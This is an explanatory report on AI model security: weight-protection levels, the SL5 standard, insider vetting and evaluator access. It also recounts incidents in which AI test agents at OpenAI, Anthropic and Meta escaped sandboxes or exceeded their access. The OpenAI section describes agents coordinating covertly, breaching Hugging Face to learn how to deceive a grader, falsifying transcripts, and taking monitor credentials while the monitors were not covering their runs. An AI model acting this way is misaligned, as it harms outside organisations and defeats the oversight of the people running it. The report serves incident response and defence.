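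Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. A strong defence in one place does not make up for a gap in another, so a host with SL4 protection on its main servers is still exposed if someone leaves a copy of the weights on an ordinary machine.

The scale is based on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the top operations of the strongest states. Each score also applies to a single operation. Ten independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, and RAND's fourth class of attacker can mount more than 100 operations a year.

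AI has also made attackers stronger since 2024. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, reports that the time from discovering a software flaw to confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. Criminals may now be capable of attacks that RAND's experts expected only from states. A host that wants to stop criminals should therefore treat SL3 as a minimum.

RAND has since extended the scale to algorithmic insights, the methods that make models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes 44 ways to steal these insights and defines five more levels for protecting them. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a thief could save years of work. Unlike weights, which fill terabytes, an insight may fit into one sentence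 of conversation. The main defence is to let each person know only part of the work. At the highest levels, this can mean restricting researchers' travel and communication, which would probably disrupt daily work more than protecting the weights would.

### The SL5 standard

RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* what a host would have to build to reach it. They wrote the standard for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that drew on advice from security leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1bn. The draft appeared in March 2026, and the June update, SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), contains 43 controls in ten families.

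The SL5 standard is an "overlay" on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency, NIST. This means it selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular purpose. For example, one control in the catalogue restricts who may enter a building without an escort but lets each organisation decide who qualifies. The SL5 standard limits unescorted access to the most thoroughly vetted employees and requires two of them to be present at all times. A host that already uses the catalogue can therefore see exactly what it would have to change.

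The standard's building requirements are based on the rules for rooms in which American intelligence agencies handle secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, with windows only where safety codes require them. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. The host's own chief security officer or site manager certifies the building, and Thiergart and colleagues list the value of such self-certification as an open question. A host that takes the standard seriously should also ask an outsider to inspect the site.

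The chips that run the models must keep the weights hidden even from the computer in which the chips are installed, and must run only code that the host has approved. Current commercial chips do not meet these requirements, and their makers do not promise that the chips will withstand physical attacks. A host has to ask for the missing features while the manufacturer is still designing the chip, because nobody can add them afterwards.

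This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, since a host cannot rebuild its data centre or redesign its chips in an emergency. A host that took all these measures would still need many other controls. At least one requirement depends on research that may not succeed. The host must screen all incoming data for hidden attacks on its models, but existing methods cannot reliably catch a sophisticated attacker.

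### Working back from 2028

The Task Force aims to make it possible, by 2028 or 2029, for hosts to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. The standard says that buildings, hardware and staff programmes need years of planning, but doesn't give a separate lead time for each. Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* puts the wait for a power connection at four years or more, compared with 12 to 18 months in 2022. Large transformers take two to four years to arrive.

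For a host that wants SL5 in operation by the end of 2028, the dates work out as follows.

| Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2028 | SL5 is in operation |
| 1 July 2028 | Last day to decide; the building, chips and vetted staff are ready |
| July 2026 | Last order for a transformer that takes two years |
| July 2024 | Last application for a new power connection; last order for a transformer that takes four years |

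As of December 2026, the two earliest dates have passed, and less than 19 months remain before the decision. The host would have to convert a building that already has power, use existing chip designs, and start vetting staff now. If it needed SL5 at the start of 2028, it would have to be ready to decide by 1 July 2027, less than seven months away.

The date SL5 arrives matters because the standard's main use is to protect a host whose AI is close to doing research without people, which OpenAI expects by 2028. SL5 will probably arrive later than that on the present course, according to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

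A host could start with a pilot facility that runs finished models but does not train new ones, as Nevo recommends in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, estimates that full-scale SL5 sites would cost tens of billions of dollars and thinks they are unlikely without government support. A pilot would not protect a model during training, but the host could move a model there if it turned out to be unexpectedly dangerous.

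### Which models need which level

The security level should depend on how much harm a thief could do with the model beyond what is possible with models that anyone can download. A host can therefore lower the protection on an old model once an equivalent is freely available.

SL5 is worth its price only for extremely dangerous models. Suppose an SL5 site costs $30bn, or $3bn a year over ten years. In the earlier worked example, society's expected loss without precautions was about $2.1bn a year, so even perfect security would not repay the site's cost. But if theft of the model could cause $1 trillion of damage, cutting the yearly chance of theft by 0.3 percentage points would cover the site's cost. Several hosts could also share a site and its cost.

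A host's most dangerous model may be one it never intends to release. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives as examples versions without safeguards, versions trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the behaviour, and versions with extra training in a dangerous skill. The essay proposes that companies protect any internal model riskier than their best public one against RAND's fourth class of attacker, which means roughly SL4.

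To apply that rule, a host needs an inventory of its internal models and a quick automatic check of each new version. Otherwise a variant that three people made for one experiment might never get a safety evaluation. The check takes some staff time, and the stricter storage rules will slow such experiments. It would be sensible to apply the stricter level to each new version until its check is complete, so that a backlog does not leave dangerous models exposed.

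Hosts can also set the level too low. Nevo criticises Google DeepMind's early 2025 plan, which called for SL2 for a model that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 is not designed to stop criminal syndicates or disloyal employees.

### Where to keep the weights

Weights are easier to protect when there are fewer copies. At SL2 a host keeps them off laptops, and at SL3 it manages all storage centrally. Under the SL5 standard, a host keeps them in "Weight Enclaves". Each enclave is inside a single building and has no direct network connection to any other enclave. The enclaves are within a larger research network that has no connection to the outside world.

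Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave. A two-terabyte model would take about four and a half hours to copy over an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second. With a cap of one megabit per second, it would take about six months, which gives the host time to notice.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits are practical. For text, they look workable. One megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, enough for about 300 AI agents each writing 100 tokens a second. If nine-tenths of that output is intermediate reasoning that can stay inside the enclave, the same connection can serve 3,000 agents. A host with far more agents would have to move more of their work inside the enclave or accept a looser limit.

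The limit is a much bigger problem for training spread across several sites, because the computers have to exchange huge amounts of data. Under the standard, any data above the limit must travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make such training infeasible, in which case the host would need one very large site instead of several smaller ones.

Isolation can also cost a host sales, because a model with no outside connection cannot serve customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues expect the lost sales to matter less as more of a model's value comes from the research it does internally. Until then, a host that depends on sales could isolate its strongest model and sell a weaker one, but it might lose customers to a rival that sells its strongest model.

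### Who may touch them

Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a thief in a given year. The chance of at least one thief is then 63% among 1,000 people and 2% among 20. If the host requires two people to approve every sensitive action, a theft needs two dishonest insiders. The chance of at least two is still 26% among 1,000 people, but only 0.02% among 20, and the two would also have to find each other. A two-person rule therefore works much better in a small group.

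A host can keep that group small by giving everyone else a restricted way to use the model. At SL3, even authorised staff work through software that lets them run or study the model without copying its weights. At SL5, nobody may write and test code interactively inside an enclave, and every program needs testing and approval before it goes in. A researcher who used to try ten small changes in an afternoon might wait days for the results. To reduce this delay, the standard lets AI models run their experiments on confined machines outside the enclave, with less review.

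The limits must apply to executives too. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Anthropic recommends industry-wide protection against insiders, including the chief executive. Without such protection, a chief executive who had lost an argument with the board could order someone to copy the model.

### Vetting staff

In October 2026 the FBI announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of bugging a conference room that the company's executives used. The device was a $14 circuit board wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television (Leavy, 2026, *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage*). According to a court filing, the engineer had a one-way ticket out of the country (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). These are accusations, and the ticket may have an innocent explanation. But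 a listening device in such a room could pick up research methods and plans without any access to the model weights.

Other companies have had insider cases. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken trade secrets before moving to OpenAI. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing secrets about the company's AI computing systems to benefit China. The conviction is the strongest evidence of the three cases, but it also did not involve model weights.

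A check before hiring cannot identify someone who turns disloyal later, so the SL5 standard combines checks with monitoring. It sorts jobs into five tiers by level of access. Everyone fills in a detailed background form, and candidates for the top two tiers and their referees are also interviewed. People in the third tier must report foreign contacts, those in the fourth must also report travel, and those in the fifth accept restrictions on later jobs. The host repeats the checks every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest.

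A private company cannot investigate people as thoroughly as a government can. It also cannot simply apply for US security clearances for its staff. A separate RAND report explains that a government agency has to sponsor each person and the job must require classified information. The SL5 Task Force is therefore developing two routes, a partnership with the government and the company's own five tiers. The partnership gives stronger assurance but may need a new law.

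Vetting slows hiring, and some good researchers will refuse it. The Task Force has not yet settled how to screen foreign researchers to an equivalent standard. Laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely a company can monitor its staff. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests asking employees which restrictions they could work under before imposing them, which could prevent some resignations.

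Monitoring can also wrongly flag people who raise safety concerns. The NIST catalogue lists disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues among the warning signs of insider crime, and an employee who keeps objecting to a dangerous project may show both. Internal audit should therefore review any decision to suspend someone's access on these grounds.

### Letting evaluators in safely

Each outside evaluator with access gives thieves another target. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day the company announced the model's limited release.

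Most evaluators do not need the weights. They can test a model through a logged connection, on a computer that the host supplies, with access that expires when the work ends. If they need a version without safeguards, the host can provide it in the same way. This arrangement costs little and suits a host at SL3.

Some research requires looking inside the model. At SL5, an evaluator could write the analysis program outside, and the host would test it, approve it and run it in the enclave. A top-tier employee must constantly escort visitors who enter the building, and the two-person rule requires a second. A six-week visit could therefore take up 60 working days of the host's most trusted employees' time.

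The approval process also gives the host a way to delay or block an awkward test. The standard's screening rules add to this problem, because under them the host quarantines attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, and many evaluators' tests consist of such attempts. A host could set a deadline for approving each test, explain any refusal in writing and record anything it removes from the results. Its security staff should be able to withhold weights and secret methods, but should not be able to withhold a finding because it is embarrassing.

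### What a small host can do

A nonprofit laboratory with a $40m budget cannot build an SL5 site, but it can avoid needing one by never holding the most dangerous weights. Its researchers could develop a method on a model that anyone can download, then ask a larger host to run the method on a frontier model. The laboratory would depend on the host's goodwill and might wait months for a result, so it should agree with the host on access and the right to publish before it starts.

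Basic protection need not be expensive. RAND advises organisations at the lowest level to rely on cloud providers and established security products, because home-made systems are more likely to create new weaknesses. SL2 mostly adds standard good practice, such as training, outside reviews and control over copies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also think the first two of their levels for insights impose little burden. A small host should also delete weights when an experiment ends, so that it doesn't keep paying to protect them.

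A small host might still create something dangerous by accident, for example by giving a downloaded model extra training in biology. Before starting such work, it should decide which test results would make it stop, and arrange for a better-protected organisation to take the weights if necessary. Nevo suggests that the pilot facilities could serve as emergency storage.

### Where the leading companies stand

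*Closing the AI Security Gap* judges frontier companies' security to be broadly equivalent to SL3. At that level, they could stop criminals and insiders, but not the better-resourced operations of states.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, compared AI companies' published safety frameworks in late 2025. Google DeepMind referred to RAND's security levels SL2, SL3 and SL4 but did not specify the measures for reaching them. OpenAI gave only illustrative examples of security controls. Meta listed possible safeguards without committing to a fixed set. The institute found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

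Anthropic's framework was more specific, naming the attackers that its security standard should stop and those it did not cover. In February 2026 the company turned SL4 into a recommendation for the whole industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic thinks some measures make sense only if rivals adopt them too. The company kept its existing protections and promised to match any rival's measures that work better and cost about the same. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still separates what the company recommends for the industry from what it plans to do itself, and the goals in its roadmap are not binding.

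Anthropic's argument that a thief can go to a less secure rival holds only when the rival has an equivalent model. A host's security matters most when its model is ahead of all others, because it then has the only copy worth stealing. Mowshowitz objects that if safety requires SL4, anything less from Anthropic must be inadequate. Companies still hesitate because most of the benefit of a host's precautions goes to outsiders, as in the worked example.

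Anthropic said in 2025 that it had implemented its third-level standard, ASL-3. Its February 2026 risk report describes two measures that go towards SL4. One allows only approved programs to run. The other limits outgoing data through the network, although SL4 requires this to be done through hardware. In April, Anthropic added that it had launched the "moonshot" research projects in its roadmap. OpenAI says it strengthened the encryption of its weights in response to Astra.

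Most public evidence about AI developers' security comes from failures. A hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. In March 2026 a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code product. The contractor incident followed in April. None of these reports describes a theft of model weights. Anthropic's run of incidents may partly reflect how closely people watch the company.

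The SL3 estimate still looks generous. RAND expects companies to check for configuration errors and review their suppliers' security by SL2. The levels are cumulative, so a company with gaps at SL2 has not reached SL3, even if it has several SL4 measures. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also gives no test results for individual companies. Having an outside team try to steal a harmless file of the same size as the weights would provide much better evidence.

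Storing a model's weights securely does not prevent every kind of copying. IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026) reports that in September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT and Gemini on an industrial scale. One way to do this, listed among RAND's 38 methods, is to train a new model on another model's answers. This requires no access to the weights, so the host has to look for suspicious patterns of use and limit how much each customer can query the model. Strict limits also inconvenience honest customers with large projects.

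### Keeping models in

A host must also keep its own models inside the environment where they are permitted to work. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes tests in which OpenAI and Anthropic both failed to do this. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider. Many defences against human insiders also help against such a model, including few permissions, approved code, limits on outgoing data and constant monitoring. But a model can work much faster than a human thief and may already have legitimate access to the systems that train its successors. The first version of the SL5 standard contains no measures specifically for this danger, so a host that follows it will have to add its own.

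## Handling an incident: how OpenAI's test models reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without being asked to. The test measured hacking ability, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. A research model that the company never planned to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

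The models were skilled enough to get in. People at OpenAI then made a series of decisions that left the tests still running more than six weeks after staff saw the first warning signs.

### From the first sighting to disclosure

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026, gives the fullest account. On 26 May, agents in training accessed the internet without permission. They had also been leaving messages for one another on an internal server that was meant only to supply them with software. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using this message board and some of the unauthorised internet access. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI let the work continue.

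The 27 June alert came from a security tool that detected agents probing the research network. Responders saw that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other machines, but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator control of the server on 26 June, but staff did not discover this until 5 July.

They discovered it because the agents created so much traffic that the server failed late on 4 July. Responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

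From 11 to 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without OpenAI's help. It announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

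OpenAI detected unusual activity on its internal systems on 19 July. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

The alert that led OpenAI to stop the evaluations came 54 days after the first sighting and 22 days after the June alert. OpenAI then took one day to warn Hugging Face and two to tell everyone else. Almost all the delay came from not recognising the danger, since the company communicated quickly once it understood what had happened.

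Even on 19 July, responders acted more slowly than the agents. The alert arrived at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert.

### Four missed chances

OpenAI has not published who told whom what, so the failures in this table are partly inferred from its account of events.

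| Date | What staff knew | What they did | Main failure | Days until 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent was using a message board, and agents had reached the internet | Let the work continue | Nobody owned the problem | 54 |
| 27 June | Agents in an evaluation were communicating and moving through the network | Advised that stopping was not required | No severity scale for this behaviour | 22 |
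| 5 to 7 July | Agents had taken control of a server | Repaired the server and restarted evaluations | Earlier findings had not reached the leaders in charge | 14 |
| 8 to 19 July | Nothing about the attack under way | Kept the evaluations running | Monitoring did not cover the work | 11 |

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, has a section on how the company detects, investigates and reports serious safety incidents. But a team that sees an agent leave an odd message during training may well regard it as a curiosity, or as somebody else's bug. OpenAI now acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. That makes it easy for each team to assume that another is responsible.

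The June responders did better in that they investigated and correctly identified the source. They may have found the answer reassuring, because the suspicious activity came from OpenAI's own test rather than an intruder. A severity scale could have countered any such reassurance by stating in advance that agents from separate tests must never coordinate, and that anyone who sees them do so must stop the run. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that Meta rated an incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level, after an employee followed an agent's advice and exposed large amounts of company data to unauthorised engineers for over two hours. A research host's scale needs to cover dangerous behaviour as well as damage, or staff will have to wait for damage before they can act.

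The July restart was the worst of the four mistakes because OpenAI had by then found proof of a serious compromise. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although one team had seen it in May and responders had seen it in June, so they treated the problem as a broken server. But the research model had trained during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available, and OpenAI later found that this training had rewarded some agents for getting around restrictions. Rebuilding the server removed one route out of the sandbox but did not change the model, which had learned to look for others. Agents found another route less than two days after the new server came online.

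From 8 July OpenAI could not see what its agents were doing, because its monitors, which read agents' written reasoning, did not cover these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and a few called it unethical and refused to join. However, OpenAI used this incident to improve its monitoring, which may therefore work less well on new kinds of behaviour. The June alert also shows that a day's warning helps little if the people who receive it decide not to act.

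### Two reports on the same attack

The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research released an independent report on the day OpenAI published its technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers examined the message board and some 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and reasoning.

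In July OpenAI said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues reached a different view of the motive. They found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of finding one another, but had no way to make the answers look honestly earned. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. In August OpenAI largely agreed, and added that the effort was pointless because its version of the scorer never made the check that the agents were trying to pass.

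The right remedy depends on the agents' motive. These agents kept going when they were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible, so hiding the answers better would not have addressed the whole problem. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

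The two reports are harder to reconcile on tampering. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a record separate from those transcripts. In any case, a host should keep its evidence where the models under investigation cannot alter it.

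Wijk and colleagues disclose several limits on their independent report. OpenAI chose the dates and questions, and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into its own systems, its investigation and its planned remedies. It could remove any non-public information, and it allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also say that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

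OpenAI was generous in other ways, extending a two-day visit to six days and supplying more data when the researchers noted gaps. There is now good independent evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. But the public has mainly OpenAI's own account of why its staff failed to stop them, which is the more important question for anyone who runs a host. The company's wording on this point is inconsistent. OpenAI says in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it published the same day it says they "should have".

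### What remains undisclosed

OpenAI has not identified who saw the activity in May, whom they told, or who approved the restart in July. It said in August that it was still reviewing how its staff had responded. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also notes that OpenAI left out the instructions it gave the agents, which might show whether anyone had told them what was off limits. Hugging Face's own report was more open and includes code and other evidence from its systems.

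Some of the remaining details may come out through the courts or state officials. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve documents. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100m of computing power for cyber defence.

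The number of people affected has kept rising. In late July OpenAI knew of four accounts on four other services that its agents had used in connection with the attack, plus a few accounts from other evaluations. On 9 September, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported further cases that outsiders had found. By 25 September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties. It had also found 53 cases in which agents posted users' images to image-hosting sites at unlisted links, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). The company is checking older runs month by month, backwards from July, so the total may rise again.

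One of the other cases began before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents left about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On 19 June, one of the agents noted that somebody was deleting the pages in alphabetical order. This was the wiki's administrator, who was cleaning up eight days before the alert that OpenAI's responders dismissed.

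OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki incident for weeks without disclosing it, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI said that Hugging Face had been a security incident, which had established disclosure rules, while the wiki was a case of misalignment, which had none. In September it said it was "past time" to define some. The EU code's reporting categories do not clearly cover the wiki case either. But the distinction is a poor guide to whom a host should warn. The administrator had the same clean-up to do whether the cause was a security flaw or a model's behaviour, and OpenAI itself now attributes the attack on Hugging Face to misalignment.

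### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review found three incidents across six runs (about one run in 23,500) in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The most serious incident exposed several hundred rows of data from a working database.

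These models had internet access without having to break out of anything, because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about that access. Claude's instructions described the test machines as offline, so it treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. That seems fair for most of the runs, but in one incident an older model worked out that its target was real and carried on.

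Anthropic handled the discovery well. It began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day, before confirming any incidents. It identified three incidents the next day, a Friday, and notified the organisations on the Monday. A weekend is a long time to leave organisations unaware that an AI model has their passwords, but Anthropic took the steps in the right order. Detection went less well. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. The review had also missed a batch of transcripts. A wider search found a fourth incident, from January, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

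In early August Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into an outside company's systems during a test, again after Irregular had mistakenly left internet access open. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* reports that Meta learned of the incident from Irregular. eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* noted at the time that Meta had not named the company or disclosed whether the model exposed any data. Because hosts share suppliers, a host that traces an incident to a supplier should make sure the supplier's other customers hear about it.

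Incidents like these are common enough that a host should expect one. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers escaped tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### A procedure for the next incident

The table sets out the steps that a host needs and compares them with the rules that OpenAI announced in August and September.

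| Step | What a host should do | OpenAI's new rules | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Monitor every run in which a model can use tools, and log odd behaviour in one place | Monitoring of all such training and tests for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or better | Cover for weaker models |
| Pause | Stop the activity unless someone can show that the alarm is false | A 30-minute limit for the most severe alerts; automatic shutdown planned | A rule for less severe alerts |
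| Escalate | Use a severity scale and give each incident one named owner | Severity levels and decision rights in development | A published scale |
| Notify | Tell everyone whose systems a model entered or altered | Notices on a rolling basis; a disclosure framework promised | A deadline |
| Investigate | Preserve evidence, look for similar cases and examine the staff's decisions | Review of past runs; outside experts | An independent review of the staff's decisions |
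| Approve the restart | Require a signature from someone outside the team, once the cause is clear | Decisions case by case; clearer rules promised on who approves | The approver's identity and the standard of proof |

The gap in monitoring matters because a model does not need advanced skills to cause harm. The Claude models in Anthropic's three incidents used only basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords. A host could reasonably monitor its weaker models less closely, but it should still monitor them when they are trying to hack something.

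The 30-minute limit would have helped on 19 July. If staff had received the alert at 12:03 and treated it as severe, they would have had to pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. The limit could also have changed the decision on 27 June. The responders had established that the agents' activity was real, so they could not have called the alert a false positive and would have been expected to pause. Both results depend on somebody classifying the alert as severe, and OpenAI was still working on its severity levels when it published the rule. In May, a team noticed something strange, possibly without any alert. A report from an employee should therefore trigger the same 30-minute limit as an automatic alert.

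A simple scale could have three levels. At the lowest, a model misuses a tool inside its own sandbox, and the team logs the problem and fixes it. At the middle level, agents that should be isolated communicate, or a model gains permissions nobody gave it. The team then pauses the run and tells the head of safety. At the highest, a model reaches the internet without permission or enters someone else's system, and the host stops all similar runs and informs the board's safety committee. On this scale, the May sighting would have ranked at the highest level from the first day.

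OpenAI's rule also lets the activity continue while staff decide. At the highest level, it would be safer to pause at once and spend the 30 minutes deciding whether to resume. For the invented host in the earlier example, at $2m a day, a half-hour pause would cost about $42,000, and a hundred false alarms a year about $4.2m. Restarting a large run can take longer than the pause, so the cost could be several times higher, but it would still be small next to the $50m or $300m programmes in that example. Interrupting an evaluation should cost less than interrupting a training run.

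The host then has to check that the pause worked. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything involving the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still running. A complete inventory of models, which a host also needs for security, would make such oversights less likely.

The host should warn outsiders as soon as it has good reason to think that a model entered their systems, even if it cannot yet explain how, because they may need to change passwords that day. Legal reporting deadlines are separate, and a host that waits until the law requires a warning may never give one.

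Before work resumes, the approver should know how the models got out, why they tried to, and whether the monitors would catch another attempt. By 7 July OpenAI had found and fixed one serious flaw, but its leaders did not know why the agents had been attacking the server, and the relevant monitors were not running. The head of safety is a sensible approver for a single evaluation. After an incident at the highest level, the board's committee should decide, because the team that wants the results is badly placed to judge its own fix.

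The September sandbox escape showed that OpenAI's changes had not solved containment, but that time the company did stop. Other hosts can check whether they would stop before a real escape happens. They can plant a harmless imitation of one in an ordinary test, without warning the staff on duty, and measure how long somebody takes to pause the run.

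## Checking the host from outside

When a host tests its own alarms, it also judges the results. Regulators, customers and the people its models could harm must take those results on trust unless an outsider can check them. How much an outsider can check depends on their access, which ranges from reading published documents to working inside the host every day.

### What each level of access can expose

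| Access | What the outsider works with | A false claim it could expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports, court records | "We kept every promise in our framework" | Anything the host keeps private |
| A finished model | The version that the host plans to release | "The model cannot write a working cyberattack" | Harm during training and internal use |
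| Unpublished evidence | Internal models, raw reasoning, logs, private reports | "Our staff survey supports this conclusion" | Evidence that the host did not hand over |
| Daily work inside | Training runs, monitors, conversations with staff | "Our monitors cover every evaluation" | Whatever falls outside the agreed scope |

Anyone can do the first kind of check. It works well for promises with a visible result, such as publishing an annual report, but poorly for promises about private conduct, so critics had to presume that OpenAI was complying with eight of its 20 restructuring commitments.

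Outsiders have tested finished or nearly finished models for years. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 they covered scheming, laboratory planning, hacking and the ability to work alone for long periods. These tests are much better at disproving a claim of safety than at confirming one. A tester who gets a model to write a working attack has shown that it can, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that it can't.

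Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why even a perfect test of a model's final version would not be enough. Internal use of the model can be dangerous before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every use. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. The Hugging Face attack began much earlier in development than outsiders usually see a model, so no test of a final version could have caught it.

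With unpublished evidence, an outsider can check whether a host has described its own findings correctly. For its report on the risk of rogue deployments, METR received internal models, their raw reasoning and private information from each company. It wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public details it could reveal. In May 2026, METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that it had counted one missing answer as a "no". The survey was also too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about risk. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since, but it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone.

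A host can also discover its own mistakes while preparing evidence for an outsider. Anthropic was assembling transcripts to share with METR when it noticed a batch that its review of hacking tests had missed, which led it to the fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

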